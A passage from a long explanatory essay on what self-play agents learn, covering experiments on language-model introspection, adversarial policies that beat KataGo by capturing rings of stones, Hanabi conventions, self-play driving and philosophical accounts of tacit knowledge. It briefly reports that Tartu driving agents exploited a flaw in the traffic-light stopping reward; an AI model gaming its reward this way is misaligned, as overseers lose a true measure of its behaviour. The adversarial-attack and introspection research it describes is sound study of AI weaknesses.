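ln P(first) − ln P(second) = ln 20 ≈ 3.0.

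The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly its answers favoured one. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

The models usually answered the grammar questions correctly, but the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A model's answers correlated about as strongly with a twin's probabilities as with its own. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result. Song and colleagues conclude that models use different knowledge to answer questions about language than to produce it.

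The two studies can both be right, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and Song and colleagues did not. Similarity may explain part of the advantage that Binder and colleagues found when they compared models from different companies. It explains less well the experiment in which GPT-4o's behaviour changed, because that experiment compared the model with an earlier version of itself.

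In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025), four models judged whether their own temperature was high or low. Temperature controls how randomly a program chooses words from a model's probabilities. The models nearly always judged it high after writing a "crazy" sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the temperature actually was. They were no better at judging themselves than at judging each other. But the test may have been too hard, because a program normally applies the temperature after the network has finished computing, so the network's activations may contain no trace of it.

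The same paper proposes a stricter definition of introspection. A model introspects only if its method of learning about itself is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with no more computation. Read strictly, the definition might exclude even a successful simulation, because an outsider could run the model on the question and look at the answer. The definition is useful in practice because a self-report is most valuable when no other method can get the information with less computation.

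### Changing the activations and asking the model

Behavioural tests can show that a model's report is accurate, but not where it came from. Researchers have therefore begun to change a model's activations and ask whether it notices, an approach introduced by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes adding a concept vector to the activations while the model processes an ordinary prompt. The text doesn't change, so the model cannot detect the vector by reading the prompt. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model could report an "overly intense, high-volume concept" after researchers injected a vector for text in capital letters.

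Claude models detected the concepts Lindsey injected into their activations only some of the time. Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate, it depends causally on the state it describes, and the model registered that state before putting it into words. Otherwise, the model might be inferring what happened from its own strange output.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such results don't establish introspection. A model could pass by noticing that something is unusual, without recognising that anyone has changed its activations. To test this, they added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported that someone had altered their activations in these trials too, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two situations. Singh and colleagues could not repeat the original experiment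 on Anthropic's Claude, which might have done better.

In some experiments, models predict labels that researchers derive from the models' activations. In one, the label indicated whether a model favoured its own knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, or a false claim in the prompt that the capital is Rome. Llama 3 70B predicted the label correctly 46% of the time. A simple classifier that received only the words "France" and "Rome" was right 50% of the time, so matching Llama's accuracy on this task doesn't require access to its activations.

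Singh and colleagues don't consider privileged access enough either. A short program could print "My activations were altered" whenever some number inside the network got too large. Its reports would be accurate and would depend on the activations, but the program would have no representation of its own state. They want evidence that one process in the model represents what another is doing.

That standard is demanding, and the study of tacit knowledge may not need all of it. An agent that reliably reported what guides its actions would have reportable knowledge even if the mechanism producing the reports were simple. But the mechanism would still matter in deciding whether to trust its reports in new situations.

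In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, from later in 2026, researchers change the activations at one position in a text, or at none, and ask the model to identify the position. The paper concludes that the model processes information about its internal state and regulates whether to express it before it answers. Identifying the position is harder than noticing that something is wrong, but a detector that responds to unusual activations at each position might be able to do it.

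*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes to check whether a model's decision and its self-report rely on the same computation. The check doesn't depend on what the report says, so a fluent explanation can't pass just by sounding right. Claude's explanation of addition would presumably fail, because it described a different method from the one that produced the sum.

Models might report more of their internal states if training rewarded them for it. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) worked with models that send each word to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts, and asked them questions such as which expert they had ranked highest in layer 17 for the word "cat". With 256 experts, a random guess is right less than 0.4% of the time. Ordinary training never shows a model this information, but Geiping found that models could learn to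 report it, along with other internal states, without losing other abilities. Geiping took the correct answers from the model's current activations rather than from an earlier copy, arguing that outdated answers would encourage the model to infer its state from the text instead of reading that state directly.

Researchers could combine these methods to test a model that has learned Kuhn poker through self-play and bluffs with a jack in some situations. They could ask the model in a separate conversation when and why it bluffs, and compare its answers with those of a nearly identical model that had studied the same games. They could then change the activations that make it bluff. If the model bluffed less but still gave the same explanation, that explanation would not depend on what guided its play.

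## How the training world limits what is learned

Even if a language model could explain its poker bluffs accurately, its explanations would cover only the kind of poker it had played. In self-play, the agent's own moves determine which positions it learns from, and the simulator determines the rules and the opponents. An agent can therefore be superhuman in the positions its games reach and fail in others that look similar to a person.

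AlphaZero's training algorithm reduces the average error over stored positions, so each type of position counts in proportion to how often it comes up. The largest possible squared error for a value estimate is 4, when the network predicts a certain win (1) and the player loses (−1). If the network made this error every time in a type of position that accounts for one in 100,000 of its training positions, it would add only 0.00004 to the average error, and a slight improvement in ordinary positions would more than make up for it. If the same positions accounted for 0.3% of training, the error would add 0.012, 300 times as much.

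Self-play removes weaknesses that the agent's own games expose, because its opponent wins by exploiting them. The simulated wrestlers that struggled against unfamiliar opponents were below human level, but research on Go shows that other weaknesses remain even in much stronger agents.

### Beating KataGo with a ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is normally safe because the opponent can't fill both at once.

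In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. They froze KataGo's weights, let the two programs play each other, and trained the adversary only on its own moves. During its tree search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started with random weights and played first against an early KataGo checkpoint, then against later checkpoints, and then against versions with more search.

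The researchers' first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule to KataGo that prevented such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. They trained a second adversary against the protected version, and it found a different weakness.

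The second adversary builds a group of stones inside KataGo's area and lets KataGo surround it. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes how the adversary then surrounds KataGo's stones from the outside. This leaves KataGo's stones in a ring with the adversary's stones on both sides, and the adversary eventually captures the whole ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, but for most of the game it typically predicts a win with more than 99% confidence, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

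More search helped KataGo, but not enough. Against the original version, without the rule about passing, the second adversary had these results:

| KataGo's search simulations per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 simulations. At 10 million, it takes more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used 600 simulations and was trained with about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Yet the adversary is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it.

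People can also use the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the paper, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, and even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, enough for a human professional to beat almost anyone.

Even Shin Jin-seo needed a two-stone handicap to beat KataGo by ordinary play, and he said before the match that nobody can currently beat AI in an even game, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026). Yet a player far weaker than Shin could give a different version of KataGo a large advantage and win, provided the game reached the right kind of position.

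### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's official training run began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was under way, a share that later rose to a few tenths of a percent. A comment under *Go has been un-solved* reports that the network's policy and value estimates changed dramatically in many of these positions within two months. By May 2023, the adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network that used only 32 simulations. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network, even with the network using 4,096 simulations. It still won by capturing rings, but in a slightly different way.

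Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and two others. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It seemed plausible that a network built around neighbouring points would have trouble with a ring that stretches across the board.

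The researchers then trained new adversaries against each program:

| Repair | Program's simulations per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions added to self-play, network from December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| More positions added, network from May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries, attacked by the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries, attacked by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
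| Transformer instead of convolutional network | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attacks in the table captured rings. They differed in the size of the ring and the stones inside it, which makes little difference to how difficult the position is for a human. The repaired programs had learned to beat the adversaries they trained against, but much of that defence failed against a new variation. The defence did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary, for example, won only 4% of its games when the program used 4,096 simulations.

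The transformer result shows that the convolutional design is not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an agent that plays only against a copy of itself may have little incentive to explore. But Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, found a similar weakness in networks that had learned from a million games between strong human players. In tests on 24 of the adversary's games, the probability of a successful attack was 70.44% for a convolutional network and 23.91% for one that combined convolutional and transformer layers. Self-play therefore can't be the only explanation. Large rings are also rare in human games, so the shortage of examples probably matters more than who played the games.

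KataGo's creator, David Wu, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the program now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. Wu still considers the underlying problem unsolved. Rings of stones can differ in size, eyes and liberties, and can race several other groups at once, so there are far too many combinations to cover with examples.

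KataGo has since gained its own transformer network. *Transformers are here*, a customer announcement from AI Sensei, reports fewer mistakes in complicated fights. There seems to be no published test of the new network on large rings, and the earlier transformer's failure is a reason not to assume that the problem is solved.

### Whether KataGo lacked a human concept

Wu, posting as lightvector in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, suggested that the network might start somewhere on a group and follow the stones in every direction, adding up liberties and eyes until it reaches the ends. A ring has no end, so the network would count the same liberties again and again.

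Suppose KataGo's ring has three liberties and the group attacking it has five. If KataGo moves first and the players take turns filling each other's liberties, KataGo loses the race. But counting round the ring three times gives nine liberties, and KataGo seems to be well ahead. The correct method is to count each empty point once, which requires keeping track of the points already counted. Wu estimates that the simpler method, which doesn't keep track, works in more than 99.9% of natural positions. Even when it gives the wrong count, the ring often survives, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a better method.

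This is a hypothesis, but two observations support it. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu notes that KataGo solves comparable problems about whether a group will survive when there is no large ring, but consistently fails when there is one. Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's activations in two positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed or broke the ring. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25, but a few parts of layer 26 differed strongly. Training on ring positions changed these same parts much as breaking the ring did. The researchers did not change the activations directly to see whether KataGo's moves would change, so the comparison is only a clue to where the error arises.

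Tseng and colleagues say that Go programs fail to represent the cyclic shape, a feature that amateurs learn easily. But KataGo could not play well without something very like the concept of liberties. If Wu is right, its concept differs slightly from the human one but agrees with it in almost every game. A researcher probing for liberties would have trouble telling the two concepts apart using only positions from ordinary games. A probe's high accuracy on such positions is therefore weak evidence that a network and a human player share a concept.

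KataGo's training also failed to teach it when one of the rules of Go matters. Most versions of the game have a "superko" rule, which forbids a move that would repeat an earlier position. Tseng and colleagues found an adversary that gets KataGo to give away two stones and then benefits because this rule prevents KataGo from recapturing. The adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network with 512 simulations. The network's input marks the moves that the rule forbids, but Wu, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, reports that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the superko rule changes. The same arrangement of stones often occurs in ordinary games, where it is harmless.

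Another example is a famous problem from *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection from the early 1700s. One player has more than a dozen connected stones that the opponent could capture immediately, but capturing them at the wrong moment loses a larger fight. Wu told Go Magic that a program trained only on normal games is "basically hopeless" at this problem. Wu therefore trained KataGo for a week on games that all started from the problem position. About halfway through, it began to find promising moves missing from the human analyses Wu had seen. The learning method could handle such a position, but normal self-play had almost never produced one.

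### Private conventions in Hanabi

In a cooperative game, both players benefit if they understand each other, so copies of an agent can develop signals that no outsider would understand. Competitive games lack this incentive because a player benefits when the opponent misunderstands its intentions.

Researchers often study this with Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) explains that players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other hints about colours and numbers and try to build five stacks, one for each colour, with the cards in order. The maximum score is 25. Agents trained together might come to use the hint "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card", whatever its colour. This works well when they play with copies of themselves, but a human partner would look for a blue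 card.

Researchers measure how much an agent depends on such conventions by comparing its score when paired with copies of itself (self-play) to its score when paired with agents from separate training runs (cross-play). *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) reports that one self-play agent scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed only in their random starting point. The researchers had picked this agent because it did well in cross-play, so a typical agent would probably lose more than three points.

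The proposed remedy, other-play, is easiest to understand in a game with ten levers. Two players each choose a lever without communicating. If they choose the same one, both receive its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained together by self-play will settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. But another pair may have settled on a different lever, since nothing distinguishes the nine from one another. If each agent has picked one of the nine at random, two agents trained separately will match one time in nine, for an average score of about 0.11.

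Other-play shuffles the nine equivalent levers for one of the players during training. The agents can no longer coordinate on "the third lever", because one agent's third lever may be the other's seventh. Choosing any of the nine now earns an average reward of 0.11, while choosing the tenth always earns 0.9. Both agents therefore learn to choose the tenth, as does every other pair trained this way. This reward is a tenth lower than the maximum, but a partner they have never trained with can work out the same choice independently.

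In Hanabi, other-play shuffles the colours. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes a two-player version in which the colours that one player sees and gives hints about are randomly remapped each game, so "blue" can no longer be a code for the leftmost card. Agents trained this way tend to hint at a card's number when it is safe to play, and the partner often plays it without knowing its colour. This is still a convention, but different training runs tend to arrive at it. The numbers can't be shuffled this way because players have to put the cards down in numerical order.

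With three players, conventions were again a problem even with other-play. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) compares it with another method, which at its first level produces agents that use no conventions:

| Training method | Score with copies | Score with agents from other runs | Score with Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| Off-belief learning, first level | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |

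The agents without conventions scored about 3.5 points less when paired with copies of themselves but lost almost nothing when paired with strangers. Neither kind of agent did well with Clone Bot, a program that imitates human players. Evidently, an agent can avoid private signals and still not understand the signals people use.

The private conventions are real knowledge of a limited kind. An agent that plays its leftmost card after the hint "blue" is right about what its copy meant. This knowledge guides its play, but the agent never reports it because its only outputs are game moves. A person who watched enough games could write the convention down in one sentence, so this is a case of *no output for words*, not of knowledge that is *not expressible*. Human conventions can be just as arbitrary, but human players can explain theirs to a newcomer before the game.

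### Learning to drive without human examples

Drivers also rely on conventions, such as who goes first when two cars meet in a narrow street. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained simulated drivers without examples of human driving. Their system, Gigaflow, accumulated 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving in ten days, according to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026). One car at 50 kilometres an hour would need more than 3,600 years to cover that distance.

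A single policy controlled the cars, cyclists and pedestrians. *SHRED* (2026) notes that all of them moved according to the same simplified model of a bicycle, and *TerraZero* (2026) adds that all the maps were synthetic. *TerraZero* still describes the resulting policies as robust when conditions differed from training. The developers randomised the simulated conditions and varied the rewards, for instance by penalising one driver more than another for the same behaviour, so each copy of the policy met others that drove differently.

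This variety seems to have mattered as well as the distance. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, researchers trained agents by self-play for 100 billion steps, then counted the collisions the agents caused among other self-play agents and among cars that followed a standard formula for adjusting speed to the car ahead. The collision counts differed, and more training was not enough to close the gap.

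*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to build on Gigaflow's ideas for use in Tartu, Estonia. The researchers trained policies on a map of the city, again without human driving data. The policies fell short of Gigaflow's results on two driving benchmarks, CARLA and Waymax. They almost always turned from the correct lane and got through the test intersections without collisions, but they ignored stop signs and exploited a flaw in the reward for stopping at traffic lights. They also relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate, much as a Hanabi agent relies on its copies. In self-play, when one car pushes into a gap, the other will usually respond as the first would in its place.

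*SPACeR* (2025) identifies this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. It proposes rewarding agents for driving in ways to which a large model of human traffic assigns high probability. Another method, HR-PPO, adds a small amount of recorded human driving. Both methods make the agents easier for people to predict, but *TerraZero* argues that imitation ties an agent to recorded behaviour and leaves less room to discover something better. An agent that learns from human examples also no longer provides a clean test of what self-play can teach by itself.

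A car's camera doesn't provide the list of positions and speeds that a simulator can. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that driving behaviour learned through self-play in simulation carried over to real-world observations in benchmark tests, after a modest adaptation of the part of the system that processes visual input. This is good evidence that the skill does not depend on simulated images, but a benchmark is easier than driving on a street where other drivers react to the car.

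There is less evidence from robots with arms and legs. In *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data* (2026), a simulated humanoid learned from recordings of human movement. Self-play served only as a test, in which two copies of the humanoid rallied for up to 25 shots. The researchers leave training by self-play to future work.

### Why a more realistic simulator can teach less

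One solution is to make the simulator more like the world, but this slows each step, and self-play needs an enormous number of steps. The fastest driving simulators run hundreds of thousands of steps per second. At 300,000 steps per second, 100 billion steps take just under four days. If added detail made the simulator a thousand times slower, the same training would take more than ten years on the same hardware.

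*Pictura* (Yin et al., 2026) describes this trade-off in driving. Simulators that produce realistic camera images cannot run nearly as many environments at once as self-play requires. *Pictura* compromises by drawing a simple view of boxes, lanes and lines from the driver's position, on the same processor that runs the policy. The agent has to handle a camera-like view, but not rain on the lens or a pedestrian in an unusual coat.

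The problem is worse in simulations of military operations. Del Rio, Szehr and Antonucci tried several reinforcement learning methods in *Command: Modern Operations*, a detailed commercial wargame. They showed that training is possible in principle, but argue that success in games like Go carries over only partly. Realistic war simulators often respond too slowly for training to be practical, and few organisations in the field have the necessary money and data.

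Training an agent in a small world saves computation, but the skill may not carry over to a larger one. Palma, Santos and Dias (2025), in *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied AlphaZero's method to a simplified board wargame, using a network that passes its activations repeatedly through the same block of layers. They trained it on a small map with few repetitions, then tested it on larger maps with more repetitions so that information had time to travel across the board. They report promising results in typical scenarios and on unfamiliar terrain. This approach can work if a large battle is mostly a bigger version of a small one, but an agent can't learn about supply lines by training on a map too small to need them.

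A crude simulator leaves out parts of the world, such as rain, while a realistic one may be so slow that the agent visits only a few of the situations it contains. In either case, the agent gets no practice in something it may later need. More computing power lets the agent visit more situations in the slow simulator, but it doesn't add what the crude one leaves out.

### Habit, or knowledge with a limited range

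These failures could mean that the agents never knew anything about Go or driving and had only learned habits that happened to work in training. They could also mean that the agents had real knowledge that was valid only within certain limits.

KataGo's games support the first interpretation in one respect. A player who understood why a group needs liberties would hardly remain 99% confident while its largest group was about to die. The repaired networks strengthen the case. They learned to handle some rings but failed on others that a human would consider equivalent, so they seem to have learned a collection of responses more than the principle.

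Habit, in the sense of stored responses, can't explain how well KataGo usually plays, because Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions and almost every middle game is new to the program. An agent with only stored responses should get worse in any unfamiliar position, while an agent that has learned a method with a limited range should play new positions well except where the method breaks down. KataGo's record fits the second pattern better, since it fails specifically when a group loops back on itself.

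The evidence on driving is less clear. An agent that ignores stop signs may have learned a lot about avoiding collisions and nothing about stop signs. Whether such an agent "knows how to drive" depends on which part of driving is in question. The same applies to the chess network whose concept probes became less accurate when the pieces started on shuffled squares.

Human skill has limits of this kind too. The better managers of the simulated sugar factory, for example, tended to know less about how it behaved away from their target. Wu says that Go players can be fooled the first time they see a "two-headed dragon", a group that loops around and seems to have two useless eyes but is safe. A skill with a limited range can still count as knowledge, because otherwise most human experts would know very little.

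People and KataGo differ most clearly in how the mistake gets corrected. Wu says that people usually understand loops soon after someone explains them, and Tseng and colleagues note that it is easy to tell a novice how to defend against the attack. KataGo has no input for an explanation, so its developers can't tell it to count each liberty once. They have to add positions to its training until the weights change, and a variation those positions don't cover may still defeat it.

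## Whether the result counts as tacit knowledge

KataGo may count liberties by one faulty method, or it may rely on thousands of stored responses. This difference matters under the definition of tacit knowledge that the philosopher Martin Davies gave in 1990. He held that a system tacitly knows a rule if a single inner structure causes the whole pattern of behaviour that the rule describes.

### Between fitting a rule and storing one

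Davies placed tacit knowledge between a weaker and a stronger kind of knowledge. In the weak sense, a system knows a rule if its behaviour fits the rule. If a chess program castles early in every game, its play fits both "Get the king to safety" and "Bring a rook towards the centre", because castling does both. The philosopher W. V. Quine had raised this problem against Noam Chomsky, who explained human speech by grammatical rules that speakers follow but cannot state. Many sets of rules fit the same sentences, so Quine asked how anyone could tell which set a speaker follows.

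In the strong sense, a system knows a rule if it stores the rule and looks it up, like a chess program with a line of code that adds points for a castled king. A neural network has no such line, but it may have a component that does the same job wherever the rule applies. Davies wanted a definition that covers this case.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, sets out his three requirements:

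- *Semantic description*: the system's inputs and outputs stand for something.
- *Causal systematicity*: when several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, the same inner cause connects each input to its output.
- *Syntactic structure*: inputs of the same kind share a physical property, which makes the system process them through that common cause. "Syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar here.

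Budding's example is a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". One version has memorised every sentence separately. Another passes all the sentences about the Eiffel Tower through one component and all those about the Brandenburg Gate through a second. The two versions give identical answers, so a researcher cannot tell them apart by their behaviour, but can do so by intervening on the network. Altering the Eiffel Tower component changes the answers to all the Eiffel Tower sentences and only those. In the version that memorised the sentences, altering one stored connection changes one answer. This is also a reply to Quine, because two sets of rules that fit the same behaviour can predict different effects of an intervention.

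### Why Davies excluded neural networks

Davies denied that typical neural networks meet the requirement of syntactic structure. Such a network spreads its representation of a word over many activations, and the pattern varies with the context. "Coffee" has one pattern in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee". If no property is common to all the patterns, nothing ensures that the network sends them through the same component, and causal systematicity fails too.

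Budding replies that the shared property needn't be identical. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar meanings have similar lists. Budding therefore requires only that inputs with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together, so that the network can detect their similarity and process them in the same way.

The evidence for causal systematicity comes from a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They disrupted its activations until it no longer completed a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris", then restored them a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. They then edited the weights in that part of the network so that the model would say the tower was in Rome. The model also answered "Rome" when the prompt was paraphrased, and most of its answers about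 other subjects stayed the same.

Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits did not carry over to paraphrases, and some changed unrelated answers. Another team later found that editing the model in other places worked about as well, so the original experiment may not have located the common cause.

The weaker requirement also excludes very few networks. Most networks, including networks that have learned nothing useful, treat nearby inputs similarly. Whether a network has tacit knowledge therefore depends mostly on causal systematicity.

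### Applying the requirements to Leela and AlphaZero

Chess networks easily meet the requirement of semantic description. Their inputs stand for pieces on squares, and their outputs stand for moves and an expected result. A network's estimate of the result can also be wrong, and the possibility of error is a mark of something that represents the world. A sceptic could object that the numbers stand for pieces only because programmers decided they should, but the words a language model processes also get their meanings from human convention.

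Whether AlphaZero meets Davies's requirement of syntactic structure depends on the concept. When White is to move, a white knight on g5 always puts a 1 in the same cell of AlphaZero's input, whatever else is on the board, so all such positions share the property Davies requires. No single cell marks an exposed king, because the king can be on many squares and face many kinds of attack.

Similarity in the input doesn't help with such concepts. In the queen sacrifice that Schut and colleagues showed a grandmaster, White wins if Black's pawn is on h6 and loses if it is on h7. The two boards are almost identical, yet the network has to treat them in opposite ways. If positions with exposed kings have a property in common, the network must produce it in its later layers. The success of linear probes suggests that it does, because one concept vector fits positions that look different. The features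 Lin and colleagues found in Leela are less consistent. The one for knight moves missed many of the squares a knight could reach, so it is common to most cases but not all.

Leela's look-ahead is the best evidence of causal systematicity in a network trained on self-play games. One attention head carries information from the square of a future move to the square of the present one in positions with different pieces on different squares, so the common pattern has a common cause. But removing the connection had a large effect in only a little more than a tenth of the puzzles, and Cruz found that a different head mattered more in some kinds of line. Leela seems to have several overlapping mechanisms, each responsible for part of the pattern.

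The Sokoban agent fits better, although it did not learn through self-play. The same concept vector represents a given direction at every square, and adding it to the agent's activations for a few squares usually redirected the agent.

For AlphaZero, the evidence on concepts such as king safety comes from probes, which do not test for a common cause. The teaching experiment with an old checkpoint provides a hint of one. After training on some of a concept's positions, the checkpoint also played better in others it had not seen. It would not have improved in those if it had stored each position separately, so something inside it must have served several positions at once. The experiment doesn't show that this was the concept vector the researchers had extracted.

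Errors can also be evidence of a common cause. If KataGo has one faulty method for counting liberties, it should make errors on large rings in general and do well elsewhere, which is roughly what happens. But correcting that method should fix the errors on all rings, and training on ring positions did not do this. Either the training taught the network a separate fix for rings like those it trained on, or the network never had a single method.

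### Structure inside and silence outside

Davies's definition is about how a system works inside, whereas Polanyi's phrase is about what a person can tell. In Budding's main example, a language model whose answers about the Eiffel Tower have a common cause has tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. That knowledge isn't tacit in Polanyi's sense, because the model will also state where the tower is when asked.

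A chess endgame table lists every position with a small number of pieces, along with the correct result. A program that plays from the table plays these positions perfectly but cannot give a reason for any move. Because each position has its own entry, the moves have no common cause, and the program fails Davies's main requirement. Few people would say that it has an insight it cannot express. Being unable to give reasons is therefore not enough for tacit knowledge, and a requirement like Davies's helps to explain what is missing.

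Under a strict reading of that requirement, a network with many overlapping mechanisms would fail just as the endgame table does. That result is awkward, because Leela plays well in positions that nobody has seen before, while the table covers only the positions on its list. It is more reasonable to treat causal systematicity as a matter of degree, in which case Leela's look-ahead has a fair amount, the Sokoban agent's plans have more, and the table has none.

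Leela also satisfies Polanyi's description, but only because it cannot output words. If someone attached a system that accurately reported its look-ahead, the look-ahead would no longer be tacit in Polanyi's sense, but it would still be tacit in Davies's, since its causes would be the same.

### Knowledge that belongs to a community

The sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge by the reason it remains unstated. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, and Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe three kinds:

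| Kind | Why it remains unstated | Example | Whether it can become explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Circumstances, such as nobody having noticed or explained it | Where to mount a part in an early laser | Yes |
| Somatic | The limits of human bodies and brains | Balancing on a bicycle | Yes, in the sense that science can describe it and a machine can reproduce it |
| Collective | It exists in the shared life of a community | Judging which scientific papers to take seriously | Not in the foreseeable future |

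The laser in the first row needed a capacitor about the size of a car battery. Scientists who worked from the circuit diagram naturally put it on the bench, and their lasers failed. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied how it mounted the capacitor, upside down above the electrode. This kept the connecting lead short, so its inductance was low. The arrangement worked whether or not the scientists understood inductance, and the explanation became widely known only later.

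Much of what AlphaZero learned can be put into words, since chess players already have terms for concepts such as material and king safety. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves without an explanation were in a similar position to the scientists who copied a working laser.

A self-play agent has no human body, but Collins's explanation of somatic knowledge applies to people who want to learn from the agent. Physics can describe how a bicycle stays upright, but a cyclist cannot do the calculations fast enough to use them. Similarly, KataGo's weights specify exactly how it judges a position, but no human could do the multiplications during a game. If knowledge counts as explicit once a machine can reproduce it, copying KataGo's file is enough to make its knowledge explicit. That is a very weak sense of "explicit", because someone can copy the file without learning anything about Go.

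Collective knowledge is the hardest kind for a self-play agent to have. Collins and Thorne illustrate it with a physics professor's paper arguing that the standard type of gravitational wave detector could not work. Collins sent the paper to specialists. One remarked that it was professionally done, but they decided not to study it further because they had never heard of the journal or the author and recognised the style of a certain kind of attack on relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn to make such judgements through years of conversation in small groups of experts, which language models cannot join.

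A self-play agent's only community is its copies and earlier versions. Its private conventions in Hanabi are a little like a shared culture, since they work only if both partners follow them. But the partners never had to explain a convention to a newcomer or argue about whether to change it. AlphaStar's league was more like a population because its agents had different weights, but they still influenced one another only through the games they played.

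Board games need little collective knowledge. Collins and Thorne contrast a salute, which is the same movement every time, with a greeting, which has to suit the occasion. A chess move is like a salute, because moving a rook to h4 has the same effect whoever is playing. Collins and Thorne readily accept that machines can surpass people at games whose rules are fixed and don't depend on a changing social context. Driving does depend on social context. The simulated drivers trained for Tartu acted as if other cars would cooperate the way their copies had, and practice with more copies would not teach them local driving customs.

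Collins and Thorne leave open whether machines could acquire collective knowledge. They imagine a language model joining a group of specialists and learning from their conversation, though it would lack the specialists' broader apprenticeship. Their view that language models fall short in original thought is already out of date. Chuma and colleagues mention that in July 2026 an AI model helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. But they also report the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that results from AI often lead to fewer seminars and collaborations than a solution normally would. This fits the idea that a community contributes something beyond the answer, such as a sense of which questions to ask next.

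### Whether words could ever be enough

Cheng (2026) argues in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* that some skills cannot be put into words even in principle. The argument is about large language models (LLMs), but Cheng extends it to robots that learn through reinforcement, and it would apply equally to self-play.

Cheng's central example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese book *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for his wrist depends on the width of the gap between the bones. That width depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he has used, which depends on the earlier angle of his wrist. Cheng calls this continuous coupling, meaning that the quantities vary smoothly and the best value of each depends on the others. If-then rules divide the world into separate cases, so Cheng concludes that no number of them can capture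 the skill.

This argument belongs to a tradition that began with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that programs built from symbols and rules would fail because human skill depends on having a body and being in a situation. He later described expertise as a continuous coupling between body and world. Cheng combines this with Paul Smolensky's 1988 argument that the units of a neural network all influence one another, so no description in symbols can be complete.

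AlphaZero seems to support Dreyfus's doubts about rules, because it learned chess by playing against itself and then beat programs full of hand-written chess knowledge. But it has no body, so his emphasis on the body seems less plausible, at least for board games.

Cheng's step from coupling to inexpressibility doesn't follow. Suppose the best wrist angle a, in degrees, and the best cutting depth d, in millimetres, depend on each other like this:

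a = 10 + 0.5d

d = 4 + 0.2a

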